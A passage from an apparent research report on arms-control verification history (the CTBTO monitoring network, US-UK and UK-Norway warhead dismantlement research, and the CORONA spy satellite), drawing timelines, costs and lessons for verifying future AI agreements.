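Equipment is also wearing out before the network is complete. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified facilities and completed 13 of them. It must then check that each rebuilt station still meets the requirements. AI hardware changes much faster than seismometers, so an AI inspectorate should expect to replace its first devices while it is still installing others elsewhere.

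The software is unfinished too. In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group approved a machine-learning program as the new starting point for analysts' work on seismic and acoustic events. Officials were still drafting the plan for validating the data centre in the sixth of its seven commissioning phases.

### What it costs

The CTBTO's budget was $139.3 million in both 2025 and 2026, counting one euro as one dollar. Actual spending in 2025 was $158 million, including $23.5 million from a capital investment fund. These figures cover the whole organisation, including its 325 staff, diplomacy and preparations for inspections, so they are too high as an estimate of the cost of running the sensors alone. But they leave out most of what host countries spend on auxiliary stations.

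The budget doesn't show what the network cost to build either, because it also covers operation and replacement. Early estimates are even less useful. In 1960, a study sponsored by the Defense Department estimated that installing 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1–5 billion. That figure turned out to include large airfields and the hire of icebreakers, and officials rejected it within weeks.

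CTBTO may not receive all the money in its approved budget. By the end of 2025, it had received about 84% of that year's contributions, down from around 94% the year before.

### In use without a treaty in force

North Korea carried out six declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* reports that the network detected all of them, and NORSAR's *About the Treaty* adds that CTBTO shared its data with other countries afterwards. This is strong evidence that the network, though incomplete, works under real conditions. It's weaker evidence that the network would detect a very small test that a country tried to hide in a cavity, since North Korea announced its tests.

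The treaty has no legal force yet because all 44 countries on a fixed list must ratify it, and nine haven't: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Almost every country supports the treaty, though. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports 187 signatures and 178 ratifications worldwide.

The network operates even though the treaty is not in force, because the treaty requires the verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect. The signatories therefore gave the Preparatory Commission the job of building, testing and provisionally running the system. They also have practical reasons to keep paying for it. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, and scientists use it to study subjects from climate change to whales.

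On-site inspection, the subject of the 1963 dispute, still can't begin until the treaty enters into force. For now, the CTBTO can only rehearse it, and chose Namibia for a full field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014. An AI agreement could also have monitoring equipment running before ratification, but the most intrusive powers would probably come last.

### Dates and costs

Research, design and construction have very different durations:

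| Stage | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research into identifying explosions | Project Vela begins, 1959 | Methods reach the standard the United States wanted in 1963, late 1960s | About 10 years |
| Design and testing of the seismic network | Group of Scientific Experts created, July 1976 | Treaty opens for signature, September 1996 | 20 years, with long gaps between tests |
| Construction of the IMS | Preparatory Commission created, November 1996 | Unfinished at the end of 2025 | At least 29 years |

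The Vienna data centre took over the daily bulletins from the prototype in February 2000. That was 41 years after Project Vela began but less than three and a half years after the treaty opened for signature, by which time nearly all the research and most of the design had been done.

| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
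|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monitoring System | August 1958, for a global control network | 1959 (Project Vela) | Seismic network in full-scale test from January 1995 | Vienna data centre took over February 2000; first station certification not found | Not reached; 307 of 337 facilities certified by the end of 2025 | Total not found; about $18 million a year outlined for US seismology in 1959 | Not found | $139.3 million a year for the whole organisation (2025 and 2026 budgets) | Not found; figures as published |

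## US and UK research on verifying warhead dismantlement

To verify that a country has dismantled a warhead, inspectors have to measure an object whose design the country wants to keep secret. The International Monitoring System avoids this problem because it detects explosions from a distance. No strategic arms-control agreement has yet allowed such measurements of warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) describes how inspections worked under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The host covered the warheads on a missile, and the inspectors counted the bumps under the cover. If they found an extra bump, the host could ask them to check it with a neutron detector to show that it wasn't nuclear. The inspectors never had to confirm that an object was a warhead or find out what happened to it later.

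### What an inspector would have to confirm

In a typical warhead, high explosives surround a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and compress it to start the nuclear explosion. Dismantlement means separating the explosives from this fissile material. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, report that this takes between five days and three weeks per warhead at Pantex, the main US dismantlement plant. Without learning the design, an inspector would have to:

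1. confirm that the object that arrives is a real warhead
2. track it through the plant, so that nobody can swap it or divert part of it
3. confirm that the parts that come out account for the whole warhead.

An inspector can test whether an object is a real warhead by checking agreed attributes, such as whether it contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The inspector can also compare its radiation with a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A template can be a much stricter test, but if the host supplied a fake for the original recording, later fakes will match it. One solution is to record the template from a weapon already on a missile in service, since a host is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Kimpson's power monitor for AI chips has the same weakness as a template.

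Tracking a warhead and its parts relies on seals, tags, cameras and radiation detectors at the doors. Inspectors usually can't watch the dismantlement because the shapes of the parts are secret, but they could search the room before the warhead goes in and after its parts come out.

In the simplest case, the warhead's parts leave in two containers, one for fissile material and one for explosives. The joint US-UK report from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, lists five possible measurements. Two confirm that each material is in its own container, which is fairly easy because any signal above an agreed threshold is enough. Another two confirm that neither material is in the other's container, which is harder because shielding can hide a signal. The fifth and most informative measurement would confirm that all the warhead's fissile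 material is in the right container, but engineers haven't fully developed the technology for it. The alternative is to look for fissile material everywhere else, but it's hard to be sure that the search hasn't missed a place.

### The 1967 field test

In 1967 the US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency tested how many secrets a convincing inspection would expose. From June to October, inspectors followed 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes through four American weapons plants. The inspectors, nearly all serving officers, worked at four levels of access. At the lowest, they could examine, weigh and measure the outside of a weapon. At the highest, they could also use radiation detectors and study X-rays.

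| Access | Correct calls on whether a weapon was real | Classified items exposed during the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48% | 34 |
| Second | 68% | 41 |
| Third | 75% | 60 |
| Highest | 80% | 112 |

An inspector who called every object real would have been right 56% of the time, so the lowest level of access was useless for spotting fakes. The second level seems to offer the best tradeoff, adding 20 percentage points of accuracy while exposing only seven more secrets. Going from the third level to the highest added just five percentage points and exposed 52 more secrets. The testers did not try to hide classified information, so a purpose-built plant with tight restrictions could probably have protected most of it. But according to the test's final report, such restrictions would leave inspectors with very low confidence.

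The hosts also cheated when inspectors analysed the recovered uranium and plutonium in laboratories the hosts controlled. For example, they remotely adjusted an instrument so that it showed 2% too much uranium-235. The inspectors caught only 7 of 187 attempts to cheat, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or laboratory staff made mistakes. Even when three professional scientists did the analysis themselves, they missed all 12 attempts. Inspectors of AI hardware would run the same risk if they reran a sample of declared work on computers that the host had prepared.

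### A warhead in the Black Sea

In July 1989 the Soviet Union let five American scientists from outside government measure a nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*. They placed a gamma-ray detector about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead and ran it for around 20 minutes. They used no information barrier. The full spectrum showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which confirmed that the missile carried weapons material.

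Most analysts agree that this single reading revealed neither the warhead's yield nor sensitive details of its design. The leader of the American team suggested that the Soviet side allowed only one reading because several, taken at different distances, could have revealed more. Later British work on real warheads found that design information might be reverse-engineered from raw radiation data, which supports this caution.

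Soviet scientists also tried to detect the warhead from further away. A neutron detector on a helicopter detected it on passes at 30 and 80 metres but couldn't identify the type of warhead. A gamma-ray detector on a nearby ship did not detect it.

Once the host gave permission, the basic measurement took minutes with existing equipment. However, nobody was trying to pass off a fake warhead, and the scientists didn't follow the warhead to dismantlement. The US government had discouraged the visit because it didn't want a similar request to board an American ship, and no second experiment took place.

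### Preparing for a treaty that never came

In 1996 the US Department of Energy began a study of how Russian inspectors might monitor dismantlement at American plants under a possible third Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The study estimated that preparing a plant would take one to two years and cost $2.5–12 million, including the first inspection. Routine inspections would then cost $120,000–200,000 each, or $5.5 million a year if inspectors stayed permanently. These estimates don't include the cost of developing the instruments.

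The study found that inspectors could reach moderate confidence without any exchange of classified information, provided the object arriving at the plant was a real warhead. Confirming that was very difficult, and inspectors might have to start tracking each warhead at the missile base or military store. The next treaty on strategic weapons, in 2002, had no verification provisions.

### The Trilateral Initiative

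From September 1996 to September 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the narrower problem of how the IAEA could confirm that the two countries' surplus weapons plutonium never went back into weapons. Much of the plutonium was still in secret shapes, so normal IAEA measurements would have revealed too much.

The parties considered four levels of verification, from monitoring only unclassified material to tracking warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They chose the second level, at which the IAEA would accept secret objects without trying to establish that they came from warheads. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that going further would have raised much greater security concerns.

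The engineers designed an information barrier that would show "pass" only if an object met three conditions:

- it contained plutonium
- it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does
- its plutonium had more than an agreed minimum mass.

A gamma-ray detector would check the first two, and a neutron counter would help measure the mass. Any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not it had ever been in a warhead. These checks were enough for the IAEA's task but far too weak to confirm that a warhead had been dismantled.

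The engineers demonstrated a prototype, and according to Shea, the two countries were close to a model verification agreement by November 2001. They never put it into force. According to *The Trilateral Initiative*, a later conference abstract by Shea (2014), the new Bush and Putin administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". They were less interested than their predecessors, and a separate deal on plutonium had drawn attention away from the project. The two countries also disagreed on what to submit for verification. The United States wanted to submit whole warhead cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first.

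The project's working group reported that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. This is strong evidence that politics stopped the project, although the engineering wasn't quite finished. The group hadn't settled what would happen if an object failed the test, or how inspectors could be sure nobody had tampered with the equipment. If the IAEA built the device, the two states might need 18 months to review it. The group preferred that the states build several copies and the IAEA take away a sample of them to examine. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for a new one.

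### The joint US-UK programme

In 1998 the British government decided to develop ways to verify reductions in nuclear weapons, and in October 2000 its scientists began working with American laboratories. A 1958 defence agreement already allowed the two countries to share nuclear secrets, so they could test instruments on real warheads. If an information barrier failed, the secret would reach only people permitted to know it. Allied governments could likewise test AI verification devices on real workloads before offering them to a rival. But tests between allies are weaker evidence of whether a rival would trust the results.

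The US and UK held four large exercises in weapons plants. In the first, a visit to Burghfield in England in May 2002, the American team played a foreign state. Even between allies, minor issues initially grew into disagreement and mistrust. When the teams met at Pantex in 2006, the staff had scripted answers, and the visitors at first wondered whether the staff were real employees.

In 2008 the teams practised tracking two types of warhead through dismantlement at Burghfield. They had no working information barrier for the exercise, so an American physicist did its job by hand. The last exercise, in November 2011, took 18 months to prepare and was much more realistic. The hosts dismantled a detailed mock-up that contained real fissile material and simulated explosives. Cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors formed a controlled "room within a room" around the work.

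Between exercises, scientists tested measuring techniques in six joint campaigns from 2001 to 2014. These are some of the main ones:

| Technique | How it works | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| TRADS (1999) | Checks the type and minimum mass of plutonium behind an information barrier | Promising, but the mass estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the object |
| TRIS (2001) | Compares gamma rays with a template behind an information barrier | Promising, and faster than most attribute checks for many identical objects |
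| Nuclear Material Identification System | Measures neutrons and gamma rays, and works best when it sends neutrons into the object | Particularly good at confirming several attributes, but radiation safety rules restrict its use in weapons plants |

The programme's report mostly describes limits like these and does not list any techniques that the scientists rejected outright. Each technique could confirm some attributes of a sealed object but none could confirm all, so a real system would need several techniques. At a 2009 workshop, experts also found some authentication technologies less useful than they had expected.

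After 15 years of research, the US and UK governments concluded that verifying warhead dismantlement was technically feasible but would take time, and that many difficult problems remained with classification, access, technology and law. They said more research was needed on data authentication, fissile material detection and the protection of sensitive information.

The 2011 exercise had also shown how hard it is to satisfy certification and authentication together. In 2013 the two countries therefore began jointly designing a radiation monitor for doorways, so that neither side would receive an unfamiliar device. Britain was already trying joint design with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. The US and UK planned to demonstrate the monitor in a weapons plant and take it through certification and authentication there.

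### How ready the technology is now

NNSA gave Congress a plan in March 2021 that sorts the technologies into three groups. GAO reported on their progress in 2023:

| Group | What it includes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Seals, and detectors that show an object isn't nuclear | Largely proven |
| Additional | Devices that confirm a warhead is present, and devices that detect explosives | Low to high; NNSA expected some to be ready by 2025 |
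| Stretch | Devices that send neutrons or X-rays into a warhead to identify its type or match it to its parts | Low; another 5–10 years |

TRIS is in the middle group. Sandia built the first version in 2001, and in July 2023 NNSA rated the third version's maturity as only medium. The laboratories' methods of protecting secret information were generally at an early stage. NNSA planned an exercise for late 2024 to test the middle group.

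The money has been modest and irregular. These are NNSA's figures for all research and development on nuclear arms-control verification, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Early development | Later development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| 2018 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| 2019 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 2020 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| 2022 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 23.7 |

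The six years add up to $70.3 million, or just under $12 million a year. None of these documents gives the number of staff.

Newer budgets are too broad to show how much is spent on warhead verification. The Department of Energy requested $819 million for nonproliferation research in fiscal year 2027, but verifying warheads is only a small part of that work. It proposed cutting its nonproliferation programmes by 10% overall.

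Long-term cost estimates are also missing. When Congress asked for a ten-year cost estimate for verification and monitoring, NNSA officials called such estimates unrealistic, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018). The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) found no meaningful strategic planning process for this work across the US government.

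### Why there is still no treaty-ready system

One explanation is that the problem is unusually hard. The US-UK programme is good evidence for this because the two countries were close allies, had real warheads to measure and could legally share secrets, yet still had gaps in the most important parts of the task after 15 years. Authentication, which the Trilateral Initiative left unsettled in 2002, was still the subject of a joint workshop in 2014.

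Safety adds to the difficulty. From 2011 to 2018, NNSA ran two campaigns at Pantex that included tests of whether the instruments were safe to use on American warheads. Laboratory staff told GAO that this taught them how hard it would be to convince another country that a measurement wouldn't damage its weapon.

The other explanation is that no treaty ever required a finished device. NNSA officials told GAO that they can't finish developing a device until negotiators define how inspectors would use it. Engineers need to know, for example, how close a detector may get to a warhead and what kind of container the warhead will be in. The low spending also supports this explanation. Project Vela's annual budget for seismology was larger than NNSA's average annual budget for all this work, even before adjusting for inflation. Early development of arms-control verification technology received no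 funding in 2020.

We would expect the baseline group to be ready under either explanation. It consists largely of equipment that New START already used, which fits the second explanation, but that equipment is also the simplest and doesn't have to measure a secret object.

A working version of TRIS existed in 2001, so basic physics can't explain why the third version was unfinished 22 years later. The remaining work was probably a mixture of building trust in the device, protecting the template and adapting the device to a treaty that nobody had written. Demand can speed up this kind of work. With two governments interested, the Trilateral Initiative produced a prototype and a nearly complete model agreement in about five years. But it did so partly by leaving out the hardest question, whether an object came from a warhead.

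The two explanations also reinforce each other. Governments are reluctant to negotiate while the equipment is unproven, and without negotiations there is little pressure to finish it. Lack of demand probably explains most of the long gaps and small budgets since 1967. But the work is also technically difficult, so if a treaty required inspectors to confirm dismantlement, the equipment would probably still take several years to be ready.

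Demand is unlikely to recover soon. Petrovics (2026) wrote in January that the agreements limiting existing arsenals had ended with no replacements in sight, and in April Mayhew and colleagues called the challenges facing arms control unprecedented. AI engineers also lack a treaty, but they don't have to wait for one to set requirements. In the 2011 exercise, the British and American teams negotiated a mock treaty between two fictional countries, which gave them definite procedures to test. A mock AI treaty could likewise give engineers definite procedures for testing network taps.

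### Dates and costs

Exercises don't count as approved or operational use here, because no inspector has relied on these systems to check compliance with an agreement.

| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead dismantlement verification (US and UK) | By 1967 (US); July 1998 (UK) | By June 1967 (US field test); October 2000 (joint programme) | Separate instruments from 1999; tracking system tested on a mock-up in November 2011 | Not reached | Not reached | Total not found; $70.3 million for all US arms-control verification research, 2017–2022 | Not found | 1997 US estimate of $120,000–200,000 per routine inspection | Not found |
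| Trilateral Initiative information barrier | September 1996 | Not found | Demonstrated by 2002 | Not reached | Not reached | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| TRIS template system | Not found | By 2001 | 2001 | Not reached; third version at medium maturity in July 2023 | Not reached | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

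## UK and Norway: building one device both sides could trust

The American and British scientists who studied warhead dismantlement could legally show each other secret objects. Britain can't do that with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. In the UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, the two countries worked on a single information barrier that both could trust and rehearsed the inspections in which they might use it.

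### What the treaty allowed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states, including the UK. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons or help other states acquire them, and Article II forbids all other members to receive or make them. If a British scientist showed a Norwegian colleague the raw radiation readings from a warhead, both countries might break the treaty. But Article VI requires every member, including Norway, to work towards disarmament. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe their project as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to research disarmament verification together.

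If nuclear-armed states inspected only each other, other countries would have to take their word for the results. The participants therefore thought that a verification system would have to include non-nuclear states to win wide international trust.

The British government also had a domestic motive. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, explains that the government was trying to keep the country's nuclear weapons despite opposition from many of its own MPs, and verification research gave it something to offer them. Plant considers this a significant but partial explanation.

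At an NPT conference in 2005, the UK offered to work with other countries, and British and Norwegian officials made contact in late 2006. Early in 2007, four Norwegian laboratories met the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads, and work began that year. VERTIC, a London-based organisation that studies verification, was an independent observer.

The two countries avoided leaking secrets by developing and testing the device without any. The first version detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal used in place of plutonium. The exercises were set in a fictional weapons plant. In the first two, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state, so the team protecting the simulated secrets had no real ones to reveal. AI engineers could similarly develop a verification device using an openly published model instead of a secret one.

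### From gamma rays to a green light

Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which scientists can use to identify them. The barrier works in four steps:

1. A germanium detector near the sealed container turns each gamma ray it absorbs into an electrical pulse. The more energy it absorbs, the larger the pulse.
2. An electronic unit sorts the pulses by size and counts them. This produces a spectrum, a graph with peaks at the energies that the material emits most.
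3. Software measures the relevant peaks and applies a rule that both sides have agreed.
4. A green light comes on if the object meets the rule, and a red light if it doesn't. The unit then deletes all the data.

In the 2009 version, the spectrum simply had to match cobalt-60, which has two strong and well-separated peaks. Plutonium is harder to analyse because its isotopes emit gamma rays at many energies, and some of the peaks overlap. The later version checks whether the sample contains enough plutonium-239 relative to plutonium-240, as the Trilateral Initiative's barrier did. In simplified form, the calculation is:

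ratio = k × (counts in a plutonium-239 peak ÷ counts in a plutonium-240 peak)

Here k corrects for how often each isotope emits the measured gamma ray and how easily that ray reaches the detector. The light is green if the ratio is above the agreed threshold. With a threshold of 10, for example, samples with ratios of 12 and 20 would both turn the light green, so the inspector wouldn't learn the exact composition, which the host may consider secret.

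Moving the container further away weakens both peaks by about the same proportion, so the ratio hardly changes. But for the same reason, the ratio doesn't show how much plutonium the container holds. In 2010 the team planned to add a check for a minimum mass, which the Trilateral Initiative's barrier already had. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes only the ratio check. A barrier can test for a minimum mass only if the host agrees to declare one, and the team had already found that each new function made the device more complex.

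### Letting both sides check the box

*NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011) lists the design aims, which included making the device as simple as possible and building it in modules from cheap commercial parts. Such parts are easier to check and cheap enough to take apart.

Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module, then take the removed one away and check it for alterations. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data, which might still hold secrets.

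Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module and has rigged one of them. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. They miss the rigged copy only if it is the one they chose, a 10% chance. If the host rigs two or more, at least one will be among the nine. This assumes the inspectors can recognise a rigged module and the host can't swap the chosen one afterwards. The method could also use up nine modules for every measurement, so it suits cheap parts much better than expensive AI chips.

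Each side also built its own unit from the joint design. AWE built the British unit, and two of the Norwegian laboratories built the other. As a result, engineers on both teams knew the device in detail and could compare their unit with the other side's.

The team wrote two versions of the later software, both doing the same calculation, to find out which was easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, but an inspector would also have to trust the compiler, the separate program that translates Ada into instructions for the processor. The other was in assembly code, which is harder for people to follow but much closer to the processor's own instructions.

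### From cobalt to plutonium

The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) dates a second jointly agreed system to 2010, and in May 2011 Høibråten called a plutonium version nearly complete. These are the main tests:

| Date | Material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Cobalt-60 | Measurements on a mock bomb during an exercise | Green light on all four occasions |
| Autumn 2012 | Plutonium samples of hundreds of grams | Trial at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present | Team modified the device to improve its accuracy |
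| 2014 | Internationally recognised standard samples of plutonium | Test of the improved analysis | Team used the data to study false passes and failures |

The device took about two years to reach the cobalt test and about five to reach the plutonium test. The later date is better for forecasting, because a verification device has to measure the material the treaty covers. Similarly, recognising one small test program would be a much earlier milestone for a tap than checking a real AI workload.

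By 2015 the barrier could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool and warned that using it in the field would be challenging. The laboratory scientists knew what each sample contained, so they could tell when the barrier's indicator light was wrong. An inspector would not know what was in a sealed container and would have to decide how far to trust a single green light.

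The project ended in 2016, when the team published the complete design, code and performance data, which let other scientists look for faults. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, reanalysed readings from the project's plutonium samples. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks, and they concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result, which a dishonest host might try to exploit.

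*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) then tried the method on data from used reactor fuel. The results agreed well with those of a standard analysis program, but other radioactive materials in the fuel caused some discrepancies, which look fixable. The analysis appeared three years after the project ended, even though the calculation was short enough to publish in full.

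Authentication was further from a solution. The detector always receives the full signal, so someone who tampered with its connection to the electronics could steal the secret readings or feed in false ones. The inspector can't take away the data-processing module after a measurement to check whether it worked correctly. Both sides also have to guard the equipment between approval and use. Norway and the United Kingdom described this work as elaborate and time-consuming, and said the risks can change as negotiators settle the inspection procedures. A device authenticated for one procedure may therefore need further checks before it is used in another.

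### Dismantling a bomb called Odin

The exercises tested whether inspectors could follow a weapon through dismantlement without learning how it worked. Norway played Torland, an invented nuclear-armed state with ten Odin bombs. The UK played Luvania, a non-nuclear state whose inspectors Torland invited to watch one of the bombs being dismantled.

The British team visited the mock plant in December 2008 to learn the layout and negotiate the rules. The hosts refused to let them use the barrier on the bomb while it was out of its container. The inspectors later admitted that they had asked partly to get a longer look at the bomb's shape.

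The inspectors returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement, which took several days. NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (2012) describes how they swept the rooms for radiation, sealed them, and checked everything that went in or out except the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts. They used the barrier to check the bomb's container at the start and, after each stage, the container that supposedly held its plutonium core.

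The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in glue to make each one unique. They photographed the random pattern and later flicked between old and new pictures on a screen to spot any change. The hosts didn't let the inspectors watch staff take the bomb out of its transport container or see the core inside it. The inspectors also had to leave their own instruments outside the high-security area.

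Several things went wrong. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal properly. They also couldn't seal tools that the hosts had covered, even though a cover might have hidden a container for smuggling out material. The hosts had too few staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised, which would be a serious security failure in a real weapons plant.

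The inspectors nevertheless reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. But neither the barrier nor the documents could prove that the object was an Odin bomb at the start. Specialists call this the initialisation problem, and Norway and the United Kingdom had no technical solution for it.

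The exercise is good evidence that the procedures were workable. But the hosts weren't trying to cheat, unlike those in the American field test of 1967, so it's weak evidence that the procedures would catch cheating.

### A less helpful host

The third exercise, in December 2010, was deliberately less friendly. The countries swapped roles, and the UK hosted the Norwegians on an AWE site, in a low-security building that staff had fitted out to resemble a high-security one. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

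The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* reports that on the first day the Norwegians asked for plans of the building, details of how the hosts would transport the bombs, and information about the container. The hosts refused all three requests and wouldn't let the inspectors confirm the site's location by GPS.

On the second day the hosts let in four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts meant 75 minutes in the whole building, including the area where visitors put on protective clothing. Changing therefore took up much of the visit.

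The teams also tested random selection, using seals. The inspectors chose two sets from the hosts' supply, took one away to cut up and analyse, and left the other for use on the container. The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the second set at points before the hosts attached it, so neither could be sure that the attached seals were the ones the inspectors had chosen. Random selection of AI verification equipment would fail in the same way if the host could swap the chosen device on its way to the server.

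The Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They couldn't identify the routes someone might use to divert material, or judge how well the seals would work on a container whose construction they didn't know. The organisers concluded that a helpful host raises inspectors' confidence. That is plausible, but the 2010 exercise also had a different team of inspectors, a different site and a much shorter visit, so we can't tell how much of the difference in confidence came from the hosts' attitude.

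Norwegian participants told Plant that it was a turning point because it convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were real.

### Four countries, and still no approved system

In the first three years, from 2007 to 2010, the two teams built working prototypes and developed a set of procedures, which they tried out. Plant judges that the early progress was more in mutual understanding than in serious technical advances. Neither team knew at first how the other might operate, and worries about breaking the NPT affected everything they did. They therefore spent some of those years learning to work together, which rival governments building an AI verification device would also have to do.

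Over the next six years, the project developed the plutonium version and published its design, but produced no device that a government had approved for inspecting real warheads. The project never aimed to finish such a device and, like the US-UK programme, wasn't tied to a treaty, so this outcome doesn't show that building one is impossible.

In December 2011 the two countries held a workshop for 12 non-nuclear states, with American experts present. Participants widely agreed that trustworthy equipment still needed major development. From 2013 the two countries ran exercises for students, partly to study how inspectors gain and lose confidence. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counts eight of these exercises and describes the field as still scientifically unexplored.

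In late 2015 the UK hosted the first meeting of what became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, with Norway, Sweden and the United States. The four countries spent two years preparing an exercise called LETTERPRESS, which they held over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. They used cases from a retired British bomb and realistic handling procedures. They practised monitoring the withdrawal of warheads from military service rather than their dismantlement. A treaty might require withdrawal much sooner.

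One senior Swedish participant told Plant that they had never learned more in two weeks. But the partners published no detailed report, and Plant thought in 2019 that they were unlikely to repeat the exercise as planned. They had also scaled back their stated aim, from a model verification protocol (a draft set of inspection rules) in 2016 to only "model verification strategies" by 2018. Plant suspects that the British and American governments were more comfortable with the weaker wording. The barrier hasn't been central to later research.

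### Dates and costs

Britain's defence ministry and Norway's foreign ministry paid for the project, but we found no separate budget for it. Plant reports that the UK spent £2.227 million on all its arms-control verification research in 2010–11 and £2.125 million in 2011–12. Those sums also cover its work with the United States, so the UK probably spent well under £2 million a year on the project with Norway.

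Plant estimates later research spending at £2–3 million a year, or less than 0.01% of the nuclear weapons budget. That percentage seems to compare one year of research with ten years of weapons spending. Using one year of each gives roughly 0.05–0.08%, which is still tiny.

| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
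|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-Norway information barrier | 2005 (UK offer to work with other states) | 2007 | June 2009 with cobalt-60; autumn 2012 with plutonium | Not reached; project ended in 2016 | Not reached | Not found; all UK arms-control verification research cost £2.1–2.2 million a year in 2010–12 | Not found; "relatively low cost" | Not found | Not found |

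## CORONA: a crash programme for satellite reconnaissance

CORONA, the American spy satellite, is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who wants verification technology quickly. Its engineers recovered their first film from space on 19 August 1960, about 30 months after President Eisenhower approved the programme. They had to satisfy only their own government, whereas the British and Norwegian engineers had to build a device that two governments could trust.

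### Choosing the system that could fly soonest

In the mid-1950s the United States didn't know how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had. From 1956 it sent U-2 spy planes to look, but Soviet radar tracked them from the first flight, and each overflight risked a diplomatic protest.

The US Air Force was already planning a replacement called WS-117L, a family of satellites that would collect photographs and other intelligence. It gave Lockheed the contract in October 1956 and expected the work to continue beyond 1965. In the main photographic design, the satellite would develop its film on board, scan it and radio the pictures down. Kenneth Greer's 1973 history, which the CIA (1995) declassified, reports that by the end of 1957 WS-117L was behind schedule and the press had worked out what it was for.

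In October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower's intelligence advisers urged the government to find something faster. According to *CORONA*, a short account from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, two of the advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, doubted that existing technology could scan and transmit sharp enough pictures, or enough of them. WS-117L also included a simpler design, in which a capsule would carry the exposed film back to Earth. The film would take days to reach an analyst, but the satellite wouldn't need a scanner or a powerful radio link.

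In December 1957 Killian, Land and a few officials agreed to split off the film-return design and build it as a crash programme. Eisenhower approved it on 7 February 1958. The plan was for about a dozen satellites to fill the gap until the more advanced ones were ready.

The government then publicly cancelled the film-return project and secretly restarted it under joint CIA and Air Force management. In April Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, dropped a camera that would scan as the whole satellite spun and chose one from a new company, Itek. The Itek camera would take sharper pictures, but the satellite had to be held steady, which was harder. Bissell submitted the final proposal on 16 April, and the only written record of its approval was reportedly a note on the back of an envelope.

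The advisers had complained that no planned system would be ready before mid-1959, and CORONA missed that date by more than a year. Though cruder, it was still ready before the scanning satellite, by then called Samos, which first reached orbit in January 1961. CORONA also took better pictures. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* reports that Samos could show objects down to about 100 feet across, compared with 40 feet for the first CORONA camera. The Air Force cancelled further flights of that version of Samos within two weeks.

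### Twelve failures

In March 1958 the contractors hoped to assemble and launch the first satellite that summer. Three weeks later Bissell promised a first launch by June 1959. The team met that date, and the first camera went up on 25 June 1959. The team needed another 14 months to get a camera and its film through a whole mission.

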